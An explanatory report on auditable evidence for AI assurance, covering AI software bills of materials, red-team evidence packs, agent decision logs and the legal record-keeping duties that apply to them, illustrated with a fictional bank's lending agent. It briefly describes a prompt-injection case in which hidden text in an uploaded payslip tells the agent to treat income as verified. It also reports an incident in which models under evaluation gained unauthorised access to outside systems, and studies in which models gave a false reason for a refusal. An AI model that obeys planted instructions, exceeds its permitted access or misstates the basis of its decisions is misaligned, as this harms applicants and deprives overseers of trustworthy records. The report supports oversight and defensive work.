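# Auditable evidence for AI assurance: red-team records, agent decision logs and AI software bills of materials

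## What counts as evidence that an AI system is safe

AI assurance means giving someone justified confidence in a claim about an AI system, through evidence that they or a third party can check. The evidence may be for a board deciding whether to launch a product, a regulator, or a customer's procurement team. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy, and the methods are still similar. An accountant checks whether a company's books are accurate by comparing its invoices and bank statements, rather than taking the company's word for it.

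Organisations that build or deploy AI can keep three main kinds of record as evidence of safety. An AI software bill of materials (AI-SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets, software and services in a system. A red-team evidence pack documents an exercise in which testers tried to make the system fail or cause harm. A decision log records, in time order, what an agent saw, had permission to do, decided and did. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, often in many steps, without a person directing each one.

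The running example is a fictional bank whose lending agent handles 50,000 applications a month. The agent reads each application, queries a credit bureau, approves loans up to €2,000 by itself and refers larger ones to a person. It runs on an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer has published its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) for download. The bank fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, for lending.

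### Claims, evidence, audits and assurance

Nobody could check the statement "The lending agent is safe." *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives almost the same sentence as an example of a statement that fails before anyone opens a record. For Zhao, a claim becomes checkable once its maker has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The bank might instead claim that for every loan above €2,000 that it paid out in March, a credit officer had approved that amount for that applicant before the money left, as version 3 of the lending policy requires.

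Evidence is anything that bears on whether a claim is true. For the March claim, that means the payment system's ledger and the approvals officers entered in the case system. A screenshot of the approval screen supports a different claim, that the feature exists. According to Zhao, only the record of a run shows what an agent did, whereas a configuration can show what it could do.

The claim that every March payout was approved is much harder to prove than to disprove. One payout with no approval contradicts it, if the approvals record is known to be complete. Supporting it requires evidence that the ledger captured every payout, and a matching approval for each one. Where a necessary record is missing, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record. A bank that lost one afternoon's approvals in a storage migration may have followed its lending policy, but it can't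 show that it did.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. It distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system. An outside firm is doing verification when it matches March loan payouts to approvals, and evaluation when it measures how often the agent turns away loan applicants who would have repaid.

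The audit is meant to provide assurance. One definition of assurance in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. A regulator who reads the outside firm's report and can follow how the firm reached its verdict has assurance about the March claim. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced developers, from lower levels where the auditor relies on what the company supplies to the highest, where the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

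Writers use "audit" and "assurance" inconsistently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for examinations of both the technology and the process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines audits as independent, which would exclude a company's internal audit team. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats auditing as one specialism within a wider assurance profession. The roadmap's usage is the most convenient because a company can also give assurance by other means, such as a risk assessment.

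### Why ordinary software records fall short

The bank already keeps source code, version numbers, test results and server logs for its conventional software. A reviewer can learn much about an old-fashioned loan-scoring program from these records. If the program rejects everyone under 21, for example, the reviewer can find the line of code that contains the rule.

A lending agent's behaviour comes from its weights and the data that shaped them, so no line of code shows why it rejected an application. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested a language model on loan applications with the same financial details but different writing. In one pair, the model approved the version in flawless English and rejected the version full of grammatical errors. It cited the credit score as its reason for the rejection, although the score was identical in both.

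*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) describes a fairness audit that used real US mortgage applications. The researchers copied applications from minority neighbourhoods, changing only the home's location to a White neighbourhood, and asked several models for reasons to deny each version. The reasons that appeared only with the minority neighbourhood were mostly ones the real lender had not cited for that applicant. They reduced agreement with the lender slightly, by at most about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the three open-weight models that showed the effect consistently. A code review would have found nothing in either study, because the code only passes text to the model and reads text back.

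Conventional testing also assumes that the same input gives the same output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that a language model can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next with no change to the system, so a developer may be unable to tell a real defect from an accident of sampling. This problem affects some tasks more than others. *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, reduced variation as far as possible by pinning the model versions, simulating the clock, and setting to zero the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Of 733 combinations of model and task, 86.6% then gave identical results on repeat runs, and most of the variation in the rest came from a few timing-sensitive tasks.

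Approval decisions are less consistent in borderline cases. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), researchers asked a DeepSeek model to decide each case four times and kept 65 on which it had split between approving and denying. When the model decided each of these cases 34 more times, it approved 24 of them between 25% and 75% of the time. Because the researchers selected close calls, the figure is weak evidence about ordinary applications. But applicants tend to dispute close calls, and for those the bank cannot find out what its agent decided in March by running the application again in October.

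Strictly speaking, language models are deterministic functions. In *Dating the Model* (2026), researchers got identical outputs across runs once they fixed the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's text. Differences in hardware or runtime environment can still change the output, they add, and they suggest "practical non-determinism" as a better name for the problem. To reproduce a decision, the bank would therefore need the whole configuration as well as the model's name and the applicant's form.

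The model may also have changed. Many organisations rent a model from a provider over the internet instead of running their own copy. With an ordinary software component, a firm sees a new version number, tests the new version and decides whether to adopt it. A hosted model can change while its address stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) draws this contrast and cites measurements from 2023 in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% in three months, with no change of version.

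*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in the company's safety evaluation. DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat" available continuously from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. The fictional bank is better placed, since it can keep its own copy of the weights. If it pays a hosting company to run them, some of the problem returns, because Abraham and Bucknall found that hosts disclosed too little about changes such as quantization, which compresses a model's weights to make it cheaper to run.

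Finally, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) observes that agents delete files, send messages and issue payments, so their failures are no longer only failures of content. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the transcript holds nearly everything that happened. The text the lending agent generated may be the least important part of its mistake, because the agent has also queried the bureau and committed the bank's money. The traces of those actions are in systems that other people run.

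### What each record is for

An AI-SBOM lists what an AI system is made of. The idea comes from manufacturing parts lists and was applied to conventional software before AI. For example, in December 2021 security researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used software component. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that the component was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. Firms with an inventory could look up whether they were exposed, while the others had to search their systems. For the lending agent, the equivalent would be news that someone had tampered with a dataset used to train a base model. The bank would want to know within the hour whether its agent used that model. This is a question of provenance, which covers where a model or dataset came from, what it derives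 from and who changed it.

The bank uses a red-team evidence pack to find out how the system fails under attack. For example, an applicant might hide text in an uploaded payslip telling the agent to treat the stated income as already verified. The bank needs to know whether anyone tested this attack, on which version and how many times, and whether the fix worked when they tried again. The inventory doesn't contain this information.

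The decision log records what the agent did in use. If an applicant complains about a refusal on 14 March, the bank has to find out what the agent read, what the bureau returned and which rule applied that day. A test from January can show that such a refusal was possible or unlikely, but not what happened to this applicant.

### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every proposal for protecting these records uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file of any size, from a one-page memo to many gigabytes of model weights. Changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. If an auditor records the hash of the red-team report in March, recomputes it in October and gets the same result, then for practical purposes the report has not changed. However, this check can't detect changes made by someone who can rewrite both the report and the stored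 hash.

A digital signature ties a file's fingerprint (its hash) to a signer, who holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Software combines the hash with the secret key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this content. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature provides proof of origin, proof of integrity, and non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot plausibly deny having signed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces the launch of an open-source tool that signs model files in this way, so that a user such as the bank can check that the weights it downloaded are the ones the developer released.

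Neither a hash nor a signature can show that the content was true when somebody wrote it. Suppose a tester at the bank ran 50 attacks, typed 500 into the report and signed it. The hash will still match and the signature will still verify. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues for registering signed statements, acknowledges that a signature may verify even though the information under it has turned out to be unreliable. Under the standard, dishonest issuers can still issue statements, but other people can hold them to account. The tester, for example, cannot later deny having written 500. The same caution applies to an attestation, a signed statement that something is the case, whether the signer is a person, an organisation or a piece of trusted hardware.

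### Four tests for any record

A record must be relevant to the claim it supports. A red-team report on the base model provides little evidence about the agent that the bank built by fine-tuning that model. A record can also lose its relevance over time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the surrounding software or the users' behaviour changes.

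Records can be incomplete in two ways. Some lack fields. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows an agent's database call but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor can count the action but not reconstruct it. Other records lack whole events, which an auditor can't discover by studying the log alone. Zhao proposes an old auditing method, tracing transactions from an independent source into the records being audited. For example, if the credit bureau billed the bank for 50,200 queries in March and the agent's log lists 50,000, the bank needs to explain the other 200, even if its log is properly signed.

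To show that a record is unaltered, developers can use hashes and signatures, which let an auditor detect later changes even if nothing prevented them. Few agent systems have this protection, and only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any form of it.

Evidence that an AI system is safe needs to be checkable by someone outside the organisation that produced it. If only a bank's own engineers can read its logs, a regulator has to take the bank's word for what they show, however complete the logs are. Assurance firms told the UK government that they often cannot get the information they need, and the government's roadmap lists commercial confidentiality and fear of exposing a system to attack among the reasons.

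### Five views and four questions

Hardly anyone in the field would reject these tests, but people disagree about which records deserve the effort. Five views are common. The legal view is that an organisation should keep what regulators and boards can demand. The supply-chain view is that the inventory comes first, since nobody can assess a system without knowing its parts. People who take the testing view give most weight to how the system held up under attack, and those who take the accountability view give most weight to what the agent did and on whose authority. The safety-case view is that records matter only as support for a current, structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Many people hold several of these views at once. For example, the bank's head of risk may want logs because the law requires them and red-team results because she doesn't trust the agent.

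The views differ on whether the records are true, what they prove if they are, how much an organisation should keep, and who should see them. The last two questions are especially awkward for the bank, because a log detailed enough to explain a refusal also contains information about the applicant's finances.

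## The legal view: keep what regulators and boards can demand

People who hold the legal view list the records that a regulator, a court or a board can require, and keep those properly before considering any others. Their best argument is enforcement. A company can drop a voluntary log when storage bills rise, but if it breaches the main duties in the EU's AI Act, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which gives whoever signs a test report a reason to be careful.

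Common duties also let outsiders compare firms. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which gave the state's AI safety law its final form, includes a finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. If every lender has to describe its testing under the same headings, a supervisor can see which one wrote almost nothing about discrimination.

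A legal list of what to log is also finite, so the fictional bank can tell its board when it has finished, whereas an engineer can always think of another field to add.

### The main duties

Most duties in the AI Act concern high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

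These duties were to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products. It amended the rules on technical documentation and monitoring but did not change the articles on logging, retention and incident reports.

The table also covers the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software products, and two state laws on developers of the most powerful models: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The last two rows cover older US financial rules that apply to AI without mentioning it.

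| Record | Who keeps it | For how long | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV) | Provider of a high-risk system | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service (Article 18) | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for systems in products |
| Automatic event logs (AI Act, Article 12) | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | At least 6 months (Articles 19 and 26) | Same dates |
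| Plan for monitoring after release (AI Act, Article 72) | Provider | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation | Same dates in practice |
| Serious-incident reports (AI Act, Article 73) | Provider | No period set; the report is due within 15 days at most | Same dates in practice |
| General-purpose model documentation (AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI) | Model provider | 10 years under the Code of Practice | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
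| Safety and security records (AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice) | Providers of models with systemic risk | 10 years, or 5 for incident records, under the Code | Same dates |
| Software bill of materials (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturer of a product with digital elements | 10 years, or the support period if longer | 11 December 2027 |
| Safety framework and model reports (SB 53) | Frontier developers | 5 years for anything redacted | 1 January 2026 |
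| Safety framework and model reports (RAISE Act, as amended) | Frontier developers | 5 years for anything redacted | 1 January 2027 |
| Business communications (SEC Rule 17a-4) | US broker-dealers | 3 years | In force |
| Credit applications (Regulation B) | US lenders | 25 months after the decision notice | In force |

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Technical documentation is the largest item. The provider has to write it before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the system's purpose and version, any pre-trained models or tools from other companies, the provenance of the training data, the cybersecurity measures and the risk-management system. It also requires test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Annex IV therefore already requires much of what goes into an AI-SBOM and a red-team evidence pack, under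 other names.

Smaller firms may supply the same elements on a simplified form. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments extended this option to companies that have fewer than 750 employees and fall below certain financial limits.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks, spot substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists particular fields, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so it lists none for lending.

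The minimum retention period for logs is six months, much shorter than the ten years for documentation. A company that kept logs only that long could delete the log of a 14 March refusal in mid-September. Under a special rule, financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. The fictional bank therefore has to look to that law for its actual retention period, and data-protection law limits how much longer than necessary it can keep the logs.

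Once the system is in use, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance, following a written plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, three months before the first providers need one. Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category matters most for a lender, because it could include discriminatory refusals. The provider has to report within 15 days of learning of an incident, and sooner for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also has, in effect, a duty to preserve evidence, because until it has informed the authorities it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

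Articles 72 and 73 bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that defines such systems is in the chapter that the European Union postponed. The table therefore gives the later dates "in practice", although the two articles themselves are outside that chapter.

A further concession exempts high-risk systems already in service when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. According to Cooley, the concession applies by type and model, so a provider can keep selling new units of an old design without extra obligations.

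### General-purpose models and software products

A lender or hospital that builds on someone else's model depends on that developer's records. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, its licence, the design choices in training, the type and provenance of the data, and the computing power and energy used.

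Providers of models with "systemic risk" also have to describe their evaluation strategies and results, any internal or external red-teaming, and how they adapted the models through alignment and fine-tuning. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

The EU's Code of Practice for these models is voluntary, but providers can rely on it to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on each model that explains why they judged the risk acceptable. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. Five samples won't reveal a rare failure, but they can show whether a test measured what it was supposed to. Signatories must also keep a record of the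 key decisions in their risk assessment.

An open-weight developer is exempt from the Annex XI documentation if its model has a free and open-source licence and no systemic risk. But Article 25 requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access the system's provider will get. The exemption from this duty for open-source suppliers doesn't cover general-purpose models, and in 2026 the European Union added fines for breaching it. In theory the fictional bank can insist on an agreement, but it's hard to picture a developer signing one with everybody who downloads its weights.

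The Cyber Resilience Act is the only EU law that explicitly requires manufacturers to keep a software bill of materials. It must be in a common machine-readable format and cover at least the product's top-level dependencies (the components it uses directly). Manufacturers do not have to publish it, and the Act does not mention models or datasets. Guidance from the G7 and from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, covers both but is not legally binding.

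### American duties

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York 72 hours.

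An earlier version of New York's law came much closer to what an auditor needs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required large developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

That duty was repealed with the rest of the original text before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement text, which she signed in March 2026, requires only summaries of the assessments and their results. It also lowers the maximum penalty for a first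 violation from $10 million to $1 million.

The loss is serious for outside checking. The public can learn from a summary that a developer tested whether its model helps people make biological weapons, and that the result was acceptable, but nobody outside the developer can use the summary to repeat the test. Some of the detail may return, because the New York State Senate allowed a new office in the state's financial regulator to consider further reporting requirements. The Trump administration is promoting a single federal law to replace state rules, but this is only a proposal to Congress.

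Financial rules are stricter about how records are stored. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, a broker-dealer must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system with a complete audit trail of changes. The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent rule for logs. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. If a chatbot writes to a client about an investment, the firm therefore has to keep the message. It's less clear whether the firm must also keep the prompts and intermediate steps that produced it.

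Regulation B, which implements the US ban on credit discrimination, similarly requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it. This applies whether a loan officer or a model made the decision.

### Demands after something goes wrong

Regulators can also demand records that no statute required a company to create. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, cited a person familiar with the investigation who said each demand was more than 50 pages long. The subpoenas sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. Marketing materials matter because a deception case depends on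 the difference between what a company told customers and what it knew. On 26 October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC's demands are known mainly through press reports, but a state subpoena from August is public. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) concerns a July incident in which OpenAI models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It orders OpenAI to describe every safety measure around the tests and produce all documents about them, including drafts and earlier versions. OpenAI must also identify every employee who raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and hand over the related documents.

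If a relevant document no longer exists, the instructions require OpenAI to state who destroyed it, when, how and why. The company must also preserve everything that may be relevant from then on, and report any loss immediately.

These demands weaken the claim that legal duties are limited in scope, because a company can finish its Annex IV documentation and still not know which emails or test runs a subpoena will cover. But they also strengthen the case for planning around the law. If asked why a document is gone, a company has a good answer in "We delete these logs after 24 months under a policy from 2025", provided the policy existed beforehand and staff followed it.

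### What a board needs on file

Directors have legal duties of their own. The best-known are the *Caremark* duties, named after a 1996 case in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Delaware's Supreme Court restated the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting and control, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so they usually lose, and directors who made a sincere effort but misjudged the risk are not liable.

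*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what an inadequate file looks like. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had food-safety manuals and commissioned audits, and managers had received repeated reports of contamination. But the board had no food-safety committee, did not regularly put food safety on its agenda and did not require managers to report problems to it. Its minutes recorded no discussion of the warnings. The court allowed the shareholders' claim against the directors to proceed, and rejected the argument that complying with food regulations amounted to oversight by the board. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

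Courts pay most attention to risks central to the business. For a lender that lets an agent approve loans, credit decisions would probably qualify. To show that it was informed, the board needs a document that assigns responsibility for the agent's risks, a schedule of reports, and a written rule on which incidents managers must escalate. It also needs the reports and minutes that record what directors asked and what management did next. These formal records have mattered even more since Delaware narrowed shareholders' inspection rights in 2025. Shareholders now usually receive minutes and board materials, and rarely emails, so a conversation left out of the minutes may not help the directors.

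*Marchand* counts against a narrow version of the legal view. Blue Bell had many of the records that regulators required, but these didn't protect the directors, because nobody had told the board about the bad news in them.

### The lending agent's list

Evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals is on the Act's high-risk list. Providers of listed systems can sometimes claim an exemption for minor tasks, but Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that they must document their assessment that it applies before releasing the system. The lending agent cannot qualify because it profiles people, which always rules out the exemption. The bank fine-tuned the model and put the agent into service under its own name, so it is both provider and deployer.

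If the bank launched a new agent in January 2028, it would need nearly everything in the first four rows of the table. It would also have to assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and the 2026 amendments let it reuse parts of its data-protection assessment for this. Its financial supervisor would check the records. The AI Office can order some companies to keep whatever data it considers necessary, but this power does not cover a bank that builds its lending system on another company's model.

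Because the existing agent is already running, the high-risk duties will not apply to it, even after December 2027, until its design changes significantly. Replacing the base model would probably count as a significant change, and rewording a prompt probably would not. Fine-tuning the model again on newer loans is less clear. The bank could have to argue about whether it has to provide an Annex IV file at all, and to win it would need a good record of every change it had made.

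Other rows don't apply to the bank. It doesn't sell the agent, so it doesn't have to provide a software bill of materials under the Cyber Resilience Act, and it is far too small a developer to fall under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, lets applicants ask for a clear explanation and a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated means. The bank will struggle to explain a refusal without a decision log, so the directive gives it a reason to keep one a year before the AI Act does.

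The list includes little about attacks. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist inputs designed to make the model err, which seems to cover hidden instructions in a payslip. But no article specifies how many attacks the bank should try, or whether it has to test again after a fix.

### Late rules and open formats

One objection to this view is that legal minimums take effect late and don't specify a format. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its record-keeping duties won't apply to the first high-risk systems until more than three years later. Even then, a bank could satisfy the wording of Article 12 with logs that no outside auditor's software can read.

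Lawmakers' answer is the harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The delay in writing these standards was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

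Two standards will cover logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Its European counterpart, the CEN-CENELEC draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, 2026), refers to it. According to VDE, a German standards organisation, the European draft's topics include logging for monitoring after release, events that deployers should monitor and content for the instructions for use.

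In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that neither standard was final. The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had gone to national standards bodies for comment. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the European edition of the international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gave a planned publication date of 14 June 2027. That would leave providers of stand-alone systems less than six months to adapt. The bank could reasonably build to the international draft now, because a final draft seldom changes much, but the European text is less settled.

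The standards may also leave firms harder to compare than supporters of the legal view would like. Under both drafts, a company decides which events to log based on its own risk assessment. Two lenders could comply with either draft, yet only one might record the text of the payslip its agent read.

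## The supply-chain view: record what the system is made of

Cybersecurity agencies have long argued that organisations can't respond to a flaw in an ordinary software component they don't know they have. People who hold the supply-chain view extend this argument to AI. They say an organisation should record what a system consists of before testing it or logging what it does.

In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US agency CISA and 17 partner agencies argue for SBOMs partly on the grounds that organisations run too much software for people to assess by hand, so they need inventories that programs can read and compare with lists of known flaws. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects SBOMs to bring the same benefit to AI, with a faster response to vulnerabilities and breaches.

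CISA wants an inventory to be complete enough that if a component isn't listed, customers can conclude that a newly reported flaw in it doesn't affect them.

Red-team reports and decision logs also depend on the inventory, because each describes the model version that was tested or running at the time. If the fictional bank can't establish which weights its lending agent used on 14 March, it can't show that it tested the same agent in January.

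### The G7 list

The US government published its first minimum elements for a software bill of materials in July 2021. They required dependencies to be listed only at the top level and did not include hashes, licences or signatures. In June 2025, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* outlined an equivalent for AI. The agencies' experts then worked out the details, and the group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* in May 2026. It has 50 elements in seven clusters, which supplement the ordinary software list.

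| Cluster | Elements | What they cover | Example for the lending agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AI-SBOM itself: its author, version, signature and date, and the tool that generated it | The bank's model team generated version 1 during the build |
| System | 9 | Producer, version, components, data flows and intended use | The agent sends applicants' details to a credit bureau |
| Models | 13 | Identity, producer, hash, description, training and licence | The fine-tuned model and its open-weight base |
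| Datasets | 10 | Content, hash, provenance, sensitivity and licence | Past loan decisions, which contain personal data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a hardware inventory if one exists | The software library that runs the model |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, the producer's security policy and links to vulnerability databases | A filter for hidden instructions in payslips |
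| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, and operational figures such as uptime | The agent's score on a robustness benchmark |

The model hash identifies one exact set of weights. If a security alert includes a hash and the bank has the same one on file, the bank has the affected model. If the hashes differ, the bank's model may still have the flaw, because fine-tuning a model, compressing it or saving its weights in another format changes the hash completely but may not remove the flaw.

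To find models derived from a flawed one, the bank needs each model's lineage, the record of which models it derives from. The G7 list puts lineage in the model description, along with capabilities and known limitations, instead of giving it a separate element. An author could therefore record it only in a paragraph that software can't search reliably. The dependency element in the metadata cluster is a better place for lineage because it can record that one component largely derives from another, and a program can follow that link.

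Training properties cover the type of learning and any later stages, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to adjust the model. A link to documentation is enough. If the bank fine-tuned its model on past decisions, the model may have learned the prejudices of past loan officers, so a reviewer looking into discrimination would probably check these properties first.

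Dataset provenance covers where the data came from, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, and how they generated any synthetic data. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this matters with a Stanford investigation that found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, an open dataset. Anyone with a model trained on that dataset would want to know. The bank can document its own loan records in full, but it can't work out from the base model's weights which texts the developer used.

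The list is voluntary. The working group considered including an element for a system's autonomy, meaning how much it decides for itself, and recognised that this would help people judge how much damage a compromise could do. It left the element out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, including safety requirements. The omission is a significant gap for agents, because a lending agent that pays out €2,000 by itself and one that only drafts recommendations could have almost the same AI-SBOM, although an attacker could do far more with the first.

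### What the 2026 software rules add

CISA's July 2026 document applies to all software, including AI, but adds no elements specific to AI and refers readers to the G7 list instead. It allows an inventory to leave out non-code files, and a file of model weights is arguably one, so a developer that followed only the CISA document could omit the model itself.

Authors should sign each inventory, a rule that is particularly useful for AI. CISA points out that accuracy and completeness still need separate checks.

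Each new version or update should also have its own SBOM, and authors should issue a revised one when they find an error. The bank would generate a new AI-SBOM each time it fine-tuned the model or updated a library. If it kept the old ones, it could look up what was running on 14 March. A reworded system prompt is a harder case, because it can change the agent's behaviour without changing the code or the weights. CISA lets authors include security-relevant configuration files, and the bank would be wise to treat the prompt as one of these.

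Finally, authors should mark missing information as either "unknown" or "withheld". The bank doesn't know what data the base model's developer used, so it can honestly enter "unknown". The developer does know, or should, so it would enter "withheld" for the same item. A customer may treat an inventory as incomplete if the author withholds essential information.

The new document also goes deeper than its 2021 predecessor and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. It calls for a list of all components, including the dependencies of dependencies.

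### CycloneDX and SPDX

Most organisations write these inventories in the CycloneDX or SPDX format. CycloneDX comes from the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit, and SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX has covered AI since version 1.5 in June 2023. Version 1.7 came out in October 2025 and became Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) that December.

CycloneDX treats a model as a component, like a software library. Its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends attaching a model card, a structured description of the model's training, performance, uses and limits. The model's entry lists the models it derives from as "ancestors". A dataset can be described inside the model card, which suits private data, or in a separate entry that several models' entries can reference.

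SPDX has covered models and datasets since version 3.0. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how SPDX's developers checked the AI extension against regulations, six industry use cases, interviews with practitioners and an industrial case study. Each model or dataset has its own entry, and labelled relationships connect the entries. The *AI* and *Dataset* profiles require every model and dataset to have both the licence its developer declared and the licence the inventory's author concluded applies. The two licences can differ, for example if someone fine-tunes a model that has a restrictive licence and publishes the result under a permissive one.

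Neither format describes training very precisely. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field is free text, so two companies could describe the same process in such different words that a search wouldn't match them. CycloneDX has fixed values such as "supervised" and "reinforcement-learning", which are easy to search but too coarse to distinguish one fine-tuned language model from another. Records can also leave out a lot. The SPDX AI Working Group's minimal example, a sentiment classifier, includes the energy used per query but no hash or lineage.

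*SPDX 3.0 AI Package* includes an optional field for autonomy, which the G7 list lacks. CycloneDX plans to go further in version 2.0, announced for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. It will let authors declare which tools an agent may call and where it needs human approval, and record what the agent has done.

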